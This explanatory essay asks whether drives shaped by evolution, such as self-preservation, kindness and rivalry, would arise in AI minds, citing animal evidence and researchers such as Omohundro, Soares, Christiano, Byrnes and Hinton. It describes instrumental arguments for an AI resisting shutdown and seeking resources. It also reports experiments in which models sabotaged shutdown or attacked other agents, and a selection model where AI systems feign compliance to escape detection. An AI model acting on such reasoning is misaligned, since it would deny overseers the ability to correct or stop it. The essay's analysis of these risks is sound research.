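There are only about 800 living species of cephalopod, but if the correlation among them were also 0.5, they too would count as about two independent observations. Because cephalopods are only distantly related to vertebrates, those two would add almost entirely new information. Real family trees are less uniform than this, and nobody has measured ρ for attachment or rivalry, so the figures only illustrate how quickly more related species stop adding information.

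The number of independent cases also depends on the trait. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and elephants to about 100 million years ago, and the ancestors that humans share with crows and octopuses lived much earlier. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and cephalopods might therefore provide five separate cases of high intelligence. For attachment they provide closer to two, because the four vertebrate groups inherited the hormones and brain regions that bonds develop from. The vertebrate groups form attachments, while cephalopods mostly do not.

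Even the octopus is only a partly independent case, because its last common ancestor with humans already had a simple nervous system. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which that ancestor also had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure inherited feature could likewise have made intelligence possible in both the octopus and human lineages. Octopuses have also passed every filter in the list except parental care after hatching, so they offer evidence about the effect of that filter but not about minds that never needed to eat or compete.

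### What observers would see in any case

A further problem with using human intelligence as evidence is that nobody could have asked about it on a planet where it had not evolved. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both, every evolved civilisation will find that its own ancestors became intelligent. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because an observation requires an observer.

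How much people can infer from their own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. One of these people learns that their room is among the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, this person should reason as if drawn at random from all the people created. They were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 99%. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before the person learns their room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

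Under the second assumption, someone who began by thinking that intelligence was equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve should end up thinking it 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely to be easy. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation of the world. Under the first assumption alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the group to draw from, human existence favours neither possibility.

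Some inferences still hold even then. Human observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they could have existed without octopuses or crows being intelligent. Intelligence in these animals is therefore evidence that evolving an octopus's abilities from a simple nervous system is not extremely hard. Getting from there to human intelligence could still be hard, because an octopus's way of thinking might not scale up.

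The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence needed. Suppose it needed n steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the planets that complete all n steps anyway, the share that finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is roughly f<sup>n</sup>. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period, so with seven such steps only about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early. Intelligence is therefore very unlikely to have needed hundreds of these steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

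Traits that were not necessary for intelligence to evolve are also informative. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth should make them think the second possibility is 100 times as likely as the first.

The same reasoning applies to human drives. If human-level intelligence can evolve only in species that care for their young, then everyone who studies the question will belong to such a species, however rare those species are among possible minds. Human attachment would then be no evidence of how common attachment is. A drive that played no part in making humans intelligent, perhaps a love of music, would be better evidence that other evolved observers have it. But this holds only if researchers would have asked about music whether or not humans liked it, and it applies only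 to evolved observers, not machines.

### The case that the bias is large

Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different as people, but their brains would be hard to tell apart, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Yudkowsky represents all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, and adds that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

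Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify a mind in about two to the power of a trillion ways, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

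The size of the space of possible minds is a strong argument against saying that every possible mind must fear death or love its children, but a much weaker argument about what is typical. Even if 99.9% of all minds capable of planning were curious, the claim that all minds are curious would be false. We cannot infer that percentage from the size of the space, and most of the minds in it will never exist.

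The petunia comparison also has a weakness. Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, agrees that the space of possible minds is very large but objects that shared parts like ATP synthase are building blocks. *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu both use the word "the", but that hardly makes them similar. People and petunias may likewise share molecules without having anything mental in common. His objection helps the case for a large bias in one way, because it means that life on Earth could have been more varied than its common chemistry suggests.

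Solé and colleagues reach a similar view by placing known systems on maps of cognition, which have large empty regions. They argue that evolution has used only a narrow range of workable designs, partly because of history and the need to save energy, and that many of the empty regions are unexplored rather than impossible. They chose the axes and judged the positions by eye, so the maps can't measure how large the gaps are. But the main pattern is plausible: animals vary widely in how much computation they do, and nearly all of them have to keep themselves alive, while artificial systems do a lot of computation with little need to maintain themselves.

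### Limits that apply to every mind

Evolved minds could still be a good guide to possible minds if physics, computation and learning leave few ways to build one. Solé and Seoane (2022) argue in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* that evolution and engineering often arrive at the same designs. Brains, artificial neural networks and the gene networks that control cells all use units that respond once their combined input passes a threshold. When engineers train artificial networks to recognise objects, some units come to respond like neurons in the human visual system, although nobody designed them to.

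Wiring provides a more exact example. In both brains and computer chips, the number of connections C between a part and the rest of the system follows a pattern known as Rent's rule:

C = kN<sup>p</sup>

The number of connections between a part and the rest of the system is about kN^p, where N is the number of elements in the part, k is the average number of connections per element, and p is about 0.8. If a part doubles in size, its outside connections grow only about 1.7 times. Long connections take up space, so the same pressure to save space may explain this pattern in both brains and chips.

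Solé and Seoane suggest that the range of alien minds may be "deeply limited". They cite the biologist Pere Alberch, who found that even malformed embryos, which selection has not shaped, fall into a few orderly kinds. By analogy, minds that selection has not shaped might also come in a limited number of forms.

Some of this agreement between brains and machines is weak evidence, because engineers borrowed the threshold unit from neuroscience. The trained visual networks and the wiring rule are better evidence, but they concern how a system processes information and don't restrict what goals it can have. For example, a chip that obeys Rent's rule can run a program that counts sand as easily as one that looks after children.

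Solé and Seoane also overestimated how much a machine would need to develop as animals did. In 2022 they judged artificial language very far from human language, and expected truly complex minds to come from evolving agents with bodies. Language models, which amount to a second sample of minds, then learned to converse at length without evolving or having bodies. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé and colleagues describe them as filling a region of rich exchange between people and machines that had been largely empty.

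The limits on computation have some bearing on a mind's drives. Heylighen thinks that, because of these limits, a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant. The limits also give it a reason not to waste effort. They would apply even to a mind that had never competed or reproduced.

### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some drives would appear in almost any capable machine, whatever its goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off or changing its goal, because either would stop it from pursuing chess. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and money, because they would help it play better.

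None of these steps involves natural selection. If the argument is right, self-preservation would be common among capable agents of every origin, so finding it in animals would not be a sign that evolved minds are a biased sample. Even something like reproduction could follow. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a machine could copy itself and spread out the copies, so that losing one would matter less.

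However, Omohundro's machine values survival only as a means, whereas people usually also value it for its own sake. If somebody offered to replace the chess robot with a better player, a robot that wanted as much good chess as possible should accept, but one that wanted to play the games itself should refuse. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that an advanced AI has reason to preserve itself because it will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals, but this reason doesn't apply when another entity would achieve them better. Bostrom adds that software agents able to copy themselves might care more about preserving their goals than about preserving any particular copy.

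*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the idea in mathematical form using a random agent, which rates each possible outcome from 0 to 1 and chooses whatever has the highest expected rating. The ratings are drawn from a symmetric distribution, so swapping outcomes would not change the probabilities. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if such an agent is likely to choose it.

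Suppose an agent gets one outcome if it is switched off and can choose among three others if it stays on. If its goal is chosen at random, so that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will stay on three times out of four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would stay on 99 times out of 100. But real goals are not chosen this way. Engineers might give a machine a goal, such as doing as it is told, that it can serve well by being switched off.

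Omohundro's argument gives good reason to expect that a capable agent with long-term goals will have some interest in survival and resources, but it does not show that this interest will outweigh everything else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, but very few seek total control over humanity.

### Which drives are likely to generalise

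Self-preservation should generalise best, at least as a means to other goals, and should be strongest in agents that have long-term goals and are hard to replace. Terror at the thought of death should generalise less well. It probably comes from the self-maintenance filter, because an animal that had to work out why staying alive was useful would often react too late.

Similarly, almost any agent with large ambitions has a use for energy and materials, but hunger is particular to creatures that must refuel a body every day. A reluctance to waste resources should be more widespread, since every mind has limits.

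Curiosity is likely in minds that learn from experience, whatever their origin, because information helps with most goals. They are less certain to enjoy novelty for its own sake, since a mind that could accurately calculate when to explore might not need that enjoyment.

Sexual desire and jealousy over mates are very unlikely outside minds that evolved to reproduce sexually. A machine might copy itself for the instrumental reasons Omohundro describes, because copies would help it achieve its goals, but it could stop once more copies no longer helped.

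Rivalry is harder to judge. Two agents that want the same resources have a reason to compete even if neither enjoys winning. Wanting high rank for its own sake probably requires a history in which rank brought benefits, and a machine might or might not have one. Resentment could also be useful to an agent that didn't evolve. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms it, and reveal that desire to deter others. This would work only if the others could check that the desire was real.

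Attachment and sympathy are the drives we have least reason to expect in minds that did not evolve. In vertebrates they probably grew out of parental care, and the vertebrates that have them inherited much of the same machinery. Octopuses became intelligent without lasting bonds. Omohundro's argument gives no other reason to expect these feelings, because an agent that keeps a companion only as a means has no reason to care what happens to the companion once it stops being useful. A machine could still acquire such feelings, or something that works like them, if its makers trained it to or if it learned them from people.

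## The dispute over whether kindness is an accident of human evolution

Some AI researchers hope it will be fairly easy to train a machine to be kind. A mind that grows up among other agents does better if it treats them well, so it might come to care about them. Human psychology gives this hope some support. People are good at spotting cheats and false friends, and sociopathy has not spread through the whole population, so caring about others in a way they can verify seems to benefit the person who cares.

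Soares argued against this hope in 2022. He claimed that human kindness came from details of human ancestry and brains that a machine's training will not reproduce, and that any kindness a machine did acquire might not last.

### Other ways to win allies

Soares starts from the claim that something other than kindness could have brought the same reproductive advantage. Kind people presumably left more children because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. Adopting some of a partner's goals is one way to earn that trust, but a long record of honesty or a mind that partners can easily read might also work. A machine might have better ways to earn trust than any animal, such as letting a partner inspect its program.

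Evidence from animals supports this premise. Ants rescue nestmates in response to a chemical, and octopuses hunt with fish, but neither shows any sign of affection. These arrangements don't need much trust, though. An octopus soon finds out whether a fish is helping, and punches it if it isn't. Apes and crows do form bonds, and their partnerships last for years, with the risk that a partner could defect at any time. Kindness may therefore be a good solution for long partnerships between animals that can't read each other's minds, even if it isn't the only one.

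### How much depends on human details

Human kindness also depends on many details. Any agent that takes on others' goals must settle how much weight to give them, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to watch for. Soares thinks evolution settled these matters in ways that depended on ancestral life and on brains made of slow neurons with little energy to spare. Power often corrupts people, but a machine with other settings might behave well for a long time and then betray its partners in quite different circumstances that nobody had thought to check.

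Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025. The page *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* on their book's website lists three conditions that plausibly mattered. Our ancestors lived in tribal groups, had limited ability to deceive one another, and could not track exactly how closely related they were. Each might have favoured kindness. If lies often fail, actually caring may be the surest way to seem caring, and poor tracking of kinship favours kindness to everyone nearby, as it did among the Nesters. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that primates would reliably evolve kindness and true friendship a second time.

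Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected to calling niceness "unnatural", because it occurs often and reliably in nature, and suggested "contingent" as a better word. Marmosets and azure-winged magpies feed their companions without being asked, and prairie voles groom stressed ones. If kindness means behavior like this, the doubt that a second evolution would produce it looks too strong.

These animals are not independent trials, however, because they inherited many of the same mechanisms for social behaviour from a common ancestor. Their kindness also goes mainly to mates, relatives and members of their group. To be kind to people, a powerful machine would have to care about strangers much weaker than itself, and on that point the animal evidence supports Soares. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives but treat neighbouring groups very differently, so a fairly small change in history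 can evidently make a great difference to how outsiders are treated.

Yudkowsky had named about ten things that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model other people, and religion. Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, drew the opposite conclusion from this list. He replied that if ten separate things pushed humans towards kindness, other minds will probably also have some things that push them that way.

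The length of the list of conditions means little until we know how they combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten conditions has an independent 1 in 10 chance of holding for some new kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, its chance is one in ten billion. If any one is enough, its chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

The evidence from marmosets and voles supports Christiano here, since they show some kindness without religion and probably without much understanding of other minds. A machine might still meet none of the ten conditions. Christiano answers that different conditions would apply to it, because people train it to please them and to imitate humans, many of whom are kind.

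### Feeling another's pain

People often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a guess about why. Our ancestors needed to predict their friends and rivals, which is hard because brains are complicated. But they could use their own brains as models, because other people's brains were similar. This modeling was not completely separate from their own feelings, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little.

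An AI can't take this shortcut in the same way, because it has no toes or pain nerves and has to learn about people from scratch. If it worked very differently from a human, it could predict that someone was in pain without feeling anything similar. Soares compares the assumption that all minds have empathy to the mistake of someone who knows only biology, sees that horses are the best vehicles around and are edible, and so might expect every good vehicle to be tasty when cooked.

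The animal evidence casts some doubt on the explanation based on ancestral politics. Zebrafish seem to catch fear from one another through a system they share with mammals, so catching fear in this way probably began long before there were apes. This is consistent with the supplement's statement that the roots of empathy may go back far beyond primates.

An origin older than humanity does not make empathy more likely in a machine, which does not share that ancestry. Psychopathy also suggests that a mind can understand feelings without being moved by them.

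One critic of Soares accepts that empathy may depend on using the same circuits for oneself and for others, and argues that, if so, engineers should build AI that way. The critic adds that machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts, so it might find shared circuits too. That is more plausible for a machine that resembles the agents around it than for one surrounded by humans.

### Whether kindness would survive reflection

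The last step in Soares's argument concerns a machine that has become somewhat kind. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Once it starts to examine itself, it may notice that this makes little sense. A human might then start caring about people who are out of sight too, but the machine might drop the kindness altogether. Small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts can have large effects. For example, someone who greatly enjoys sneering at opponents may eventually stop because of a slight doubt about it.

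A mind that already valued kindness, and approved of valuing it, would have a reason to avoid any change that removed that value, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist losing its interest in chess. So the danger is mainly in the period before the value is secure. Other animals provide little evidence about this, since no other species is known to revise its motives by thinking about them. Humans have mostly kept their drives after learning why they evolved, and some have come to care about more people through argument, but humans are only one species and were already fairly social to begin with.

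### Copying the mechanism instead of the history

Even if human kindness began as an accident, researchers might not need to repeat it. Supporters of this view point out that the Wright brothers studied birds and did not have to evolve them again. Evolution produced genes that build a brain, and the brain learns its values over a lifetime instead of inheriting them directly. This learning leads to kindness fairly reliably, even when its inputs change. Blind people, for example, miss every visual cue that might trigger an inborn social reward, but they seem to care about others as much as anyone does.

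Others object that people are kind to each other but much less so to weaker creatures, as the small number of vegans suggests. One reply is to estimate how far humans fall short. Choosing the kindest of n people takes log<sub>2</sub> n bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If only one person in a million were kind enough to trust with great power over the weak, finding that person would take about 20 bits. One in a billion would take about 30, which is still very little selection by the standards of machine learning.

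The calculation gives reason for optimism about how much kinder people could become. But it starts with people, who already have the mechanism, so it can't show how much work it would take to give a machine one.

### How little kindness might be enough

Christiano also argues that a machine would not need to be very kind to treat humans well. People eat cows, but they care a little about what cows want, and Christiano thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of any weak creatures that existed. A superintelligence could have such enormous resources that a trillionth of them would give humans a good life. Because this slight concern would use so little, selection or training would exert little pressure to remove it.

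Soares grants that a trillionth of a machine's resources, used in exactly the right way, would give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that the machine would use it that way. A machine that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences, for instance, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted.

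Christiano's main evidence is that the one intelligent species we know well has some concern for the weak. He argues that humans did not pick out kindness just because they happen to have it, since any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind. By contrast, humans would ask whether AI will like art just because they happen to like it themselves.

This reasoning works only if unkind species could also have developed high intelligence or technology. If either requires some kindness, the observation selection effect applies here too, and the human case is weaker evidence about minds in general.

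Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He also accepts that long enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove the kindness. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to do without them, whereas engineers keep training a machine as it becomes more capable.

### Byrnes and the inborn social drives

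Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to identify the mechanism behind human kindness. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts in a random state and learns during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives that act like the reward in reinforcement learning. Compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness all develop from a few of these drives.

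On this account, a learner without the social drives could become highly intelligent and care about nobody. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that we should expect this of a superintelligence that searches for whatever actions best achieve its goals. If its goal is to make people happy, it may drug them, and if it loses reward for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain such ruthlessness. Byrnes thinks programmers would have to build something similar into machines, and that nobody yet knows how. He exempts current language models because he thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating people.

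In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes sorts the most important social drives into four:

| | Response to how the other feels | Response to how the other feels about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Towards friends | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Approval: wanting them to like and admire one |
| Towards enemies | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick fights |

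Byrnes would leave the two drives towards enemies out of an AI. Sympathy alone would not be enough, because a machine that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. The desire for approval makes people proud of being honest and of respecting what others want, and he hopes some version of it could restrain a machine.

Byrnes sees several ways for this to go wrong. Human sympathy responds to cues such as faces and voices, so a machine with a similar drive might waste its efforts on teddy bears, or care no more about people than people do about bacteria. Pride in honesty may also depend on the risk of being caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could detect. But some people try to act in ways that Jesus or a fictional character would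 approve of, even though they cannot manipulate either.

Much of the animal evidence fits Byrnes's account. The old social behaviour network that vertebrates share lies mainly where he puts the inborn drives, and voles differ in bonding without any obvious difference in intelligence. The division between inborn drives and learning may be less clear than he suggests, though, because consolation in voles depends partly on the cortex. An inborn signal could still be acting on a learning region, but copying the drive might then require copying part of that region too.

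### Maternal instincts and built-in objectives

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a more widely publicised proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any intelligent AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and he doubts that humans could keep a much cleverer machine submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton therefore wants researchers to give AI "maternal instincts", and that he expects AI to replace humans if it does not parent them. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

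In reply to the worry about reflection, Hinton says most such machines would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want people to die. In a later talk in Toronto, reported in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He admits he does not know how to build the instinct, and calls the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

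Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own approach, "objective-driven AI". In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he proposes machines that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within hard-wired guardrails. These would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts. He adds that, as a useful side effect of parental instincts, people and many other animals also look after helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

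Both proposals are consistent with much of what Soares and Byrnes say, since they treat care as something people must build in rather than a result of intelligence. The main difficulty is specifying that care. In his critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes LeCun's suggestion that a machine could feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". A powerful machine with that drive would have the same reason to drug people as one told to make them happy. Submission might prevent this, but Hinton thinks a cleverer machine would find ways around it.

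Other critics object to the goal itself. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's framing is wrong because nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values. Harrison Dupré asks in *Mommy Issues* whether a maternal instinct exists.

Something like a maternal drive exists in many mammals, but it is less reliable than Hinton's comparison suggests, as infanticide among foragers shows. Under Hamilton's rule, it need not extend to other mothers' young. A machine would not need a genetic reason to care if engineers could install the drive directly, but they would have to choose whom it cared about. The kindness to other species that LeCun describes is a side effect, and it varies a great deal between people.

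A mother's care also gives her baby influence over her, but not control. She responds to its crying but still decides where it sleeps and what it eats. Hinton later made a similar point about machines, warning in September 2026 that an AI much smarter than people would often take control from them simply because that is how to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A machine with maternal instincts might therefore keep people safe and well without letting them run their own affairs, which is close to what Li objects to.

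## Language models as minds not produced by natural selection

The dispute about kindness mostly concerns machines that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already compare animals with language models, which never have to survive or reproduce. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. They then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks, usually as a helpful assistant.

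In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. The struggle to survive and reproduce gave animals drives such as fear and a desire for status, and social life led them to devote much of their brainpower to one another. A language model learns mainly by imitating human text. Developers then reward it for solving problems, and they increasingly choose between versions by testing which users come back to. Karpathy thinks these pressures produce a "shape shifter" that can imitate any kind of writer, tries to guess what each task rewards, and craves users' approval.

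An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, so selection favours all-round competence. Nothing comparable happens to a language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", which may be why models' abilities are so uneven.

Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but says the contact is muddled because the models learn from what humans have made. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes an interview in which Karpathy compares the models to ghosts or spirits instead of animals.

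Language models are therefore only a partly independent second sample of minds. None of them had ancestors that needed food or mates, but they learned from the writing of people who had such ancestors. If a model can pick up a drive from text, then humans and models that share it are no more independent as cases than two related species. A missing drive is more informative, because the model could have learned it from the training text. A highly intelligent model without jealousy, for example, would be good evidence that intelligence doesn't require jealousy, even if developers had deliberately trained it away.

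### Whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate

Before the rise of language models, some scientists had argued that people expect the wrong drives from machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and concludes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that despots exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans, and that people who expect a clever machine to overthrow its makers are projecting an alpha male's psychology onto it.

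The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They suggest that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them.

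These sex differences are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for dominance. Males and females of one species probably have similar intelligence, so something else, such as hormones, must explain why only the males fight for rank. But the argument covers only dominance as a final goal, not as a means to another goal. Pinker asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. Omohundro's chess robot is one answer, because its only goal is to keep playing and a safeguard that shut it down would prevent that.

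### Wild selection and domestication

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, challenged a different step, arguing that AI systems do undergo natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, who criticise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it as follows: AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

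Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development involves selection. But dog breeding does too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders don't breed from aggressive ones. The effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, so for now AI is domesticated, like Belyaev's foxes. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, because people can select for dangerous traits, as breeders of fighting dogs do, and some armies want lethal machines.

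Boudry (2025) also points out in *The Selfish Machine* that cattle and pigs still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. Breeders started with wild animals and never fully removed their instinct to survive. A language model has no wild ancestors, but it might pick up a similar instinct from the human text it learns from.

The main objection to the domestication argument is that a clever AI could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would pretend only if it were already selfish, so pretence can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but if a model picked up some selfishness from text, breeders who couldn't detect it would fail to remove it.

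*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among four inherited types of AI: self-directed, compliant, displaying and escaping. In its simplest case, selection favours whichever type multiplies fastest once humans have restricted the systems they judge to be self-directed. An example with invented numbers shows why detection matters. Suppose self-directed systems would make 20% more copies than compliant ones if nobody interfered, and people stop a fraction q of them from copying. For every copy of a compliant system, there are 1.2 × (1 − q) copies of a self-directed one. Compliance spreads if people stop more than a sixth of the self-directed systems. If those systems put on a good enough display that people stop only a tenth, the ratio is 1.08 and self-direction spreads.

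Customers also act as breeders, but they can't detect every undesirable trait. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer in a fiercely competitive market because passengers wanted safety. Passengers hear about crashes, though, whereas a shopper may never discover that an advertisement was false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

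So competition can produce deception that no customer asked for. It did not produce selfishness here, because the lies helped the seller and not the model. This is closer to Heylighen's prediction that selection for usefulness will make AI sycophantic rather than domineering.

The two sides agree about what would happen if human control ended. In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems evolve in the open. Boudry and Friederich likewise think that superintelligent AIs that copied themselves freely and competed for resources would be a grave danger. The two sides differ mainly over how close that situation is.

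### Whether selection shapes goals and beliefs together

Some posts from 2026 argue that selection ties goals to intelligence more closely than either side of this dispute assumes. One argument is that an agent can only have goals that it can represent in its picture of the world, so a worm with 302 neurons can't want a job. Animals evolved to represent the things that mattered for their reproduction, so their beliefs and goals developed together. This describes animals well, but the constraint applies mostly to simple minds, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis already accept that a simple mind can't hold a complicated goal.

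*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might lose to a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. As the maximiser learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new picture of the world, and the rival would not. It also argues that human drives broadened as people learned more, so that an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the universe.

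The burden might be tiny, though, since people who learn that their friends are made of atoms easily stay fond of them. A commenter also objects that where copying takes almost no resources, swarms of simple agents might outcompete clever ones, much as ants thrive without being clever.

The essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets as their concepts change. Developers could test this by giving the same odd goal to a series of increasingly capable models and checking whether the goal drifts towards gaining knowledge and keeping options open.

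### Survival in a simulated world

A language model that acts as though it has a drive may be imitating people or fictional characters, repeating behaviour that its training rewarded, or reasoning that the behaviour serves some other goal. Imitation should depend on the wording of the situation and on the text the model learned from. Rewarded behaviour should get stronger with more training of that kind. Behaviour that comes from reasoning should stop when it no longer serves the goal.

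In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a grid. The agents used energy, replenished it at energy sources, and died if they ran out. They were given no goal, but were told that they could share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy.

In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no way to get more from their environment. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages seem to come from only six trials per model.

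Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17% and those of one Gemini model to zero, but made no difference to the other Gemini model. Masumori and Ikegami take the change in GPT-4o as a sign that it has a real survival instinct, which a game doesn't trigger. It could equally mean that the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, describes the goals of evolved creatures as drives that persist across contexts. A starving animal would still be hungry if its situation were described as a game.

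In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33% for three of those seven. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as larger models, so this test gives no sign that more capable models have a stronger urge to survive.

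Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. But an agent might also turn back because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, and so fail its task. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell the agent that the poison takes effect only after it has delivered the treasure. An agent that still turned back would be avoiding death for some reason other than the task.

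### Resisting shutdown

Tests of whether models resist being switched off have similar problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that the company was abandoning this aim and shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do". But survival was the obvious way to carry out the instructions, so the test can't show that the chatbot valued it for its own sake. A better test would also tell the chatbot that its replacement would promote renewable energy more effectively.

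*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. Later work traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Rewards may contribute in other cases. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

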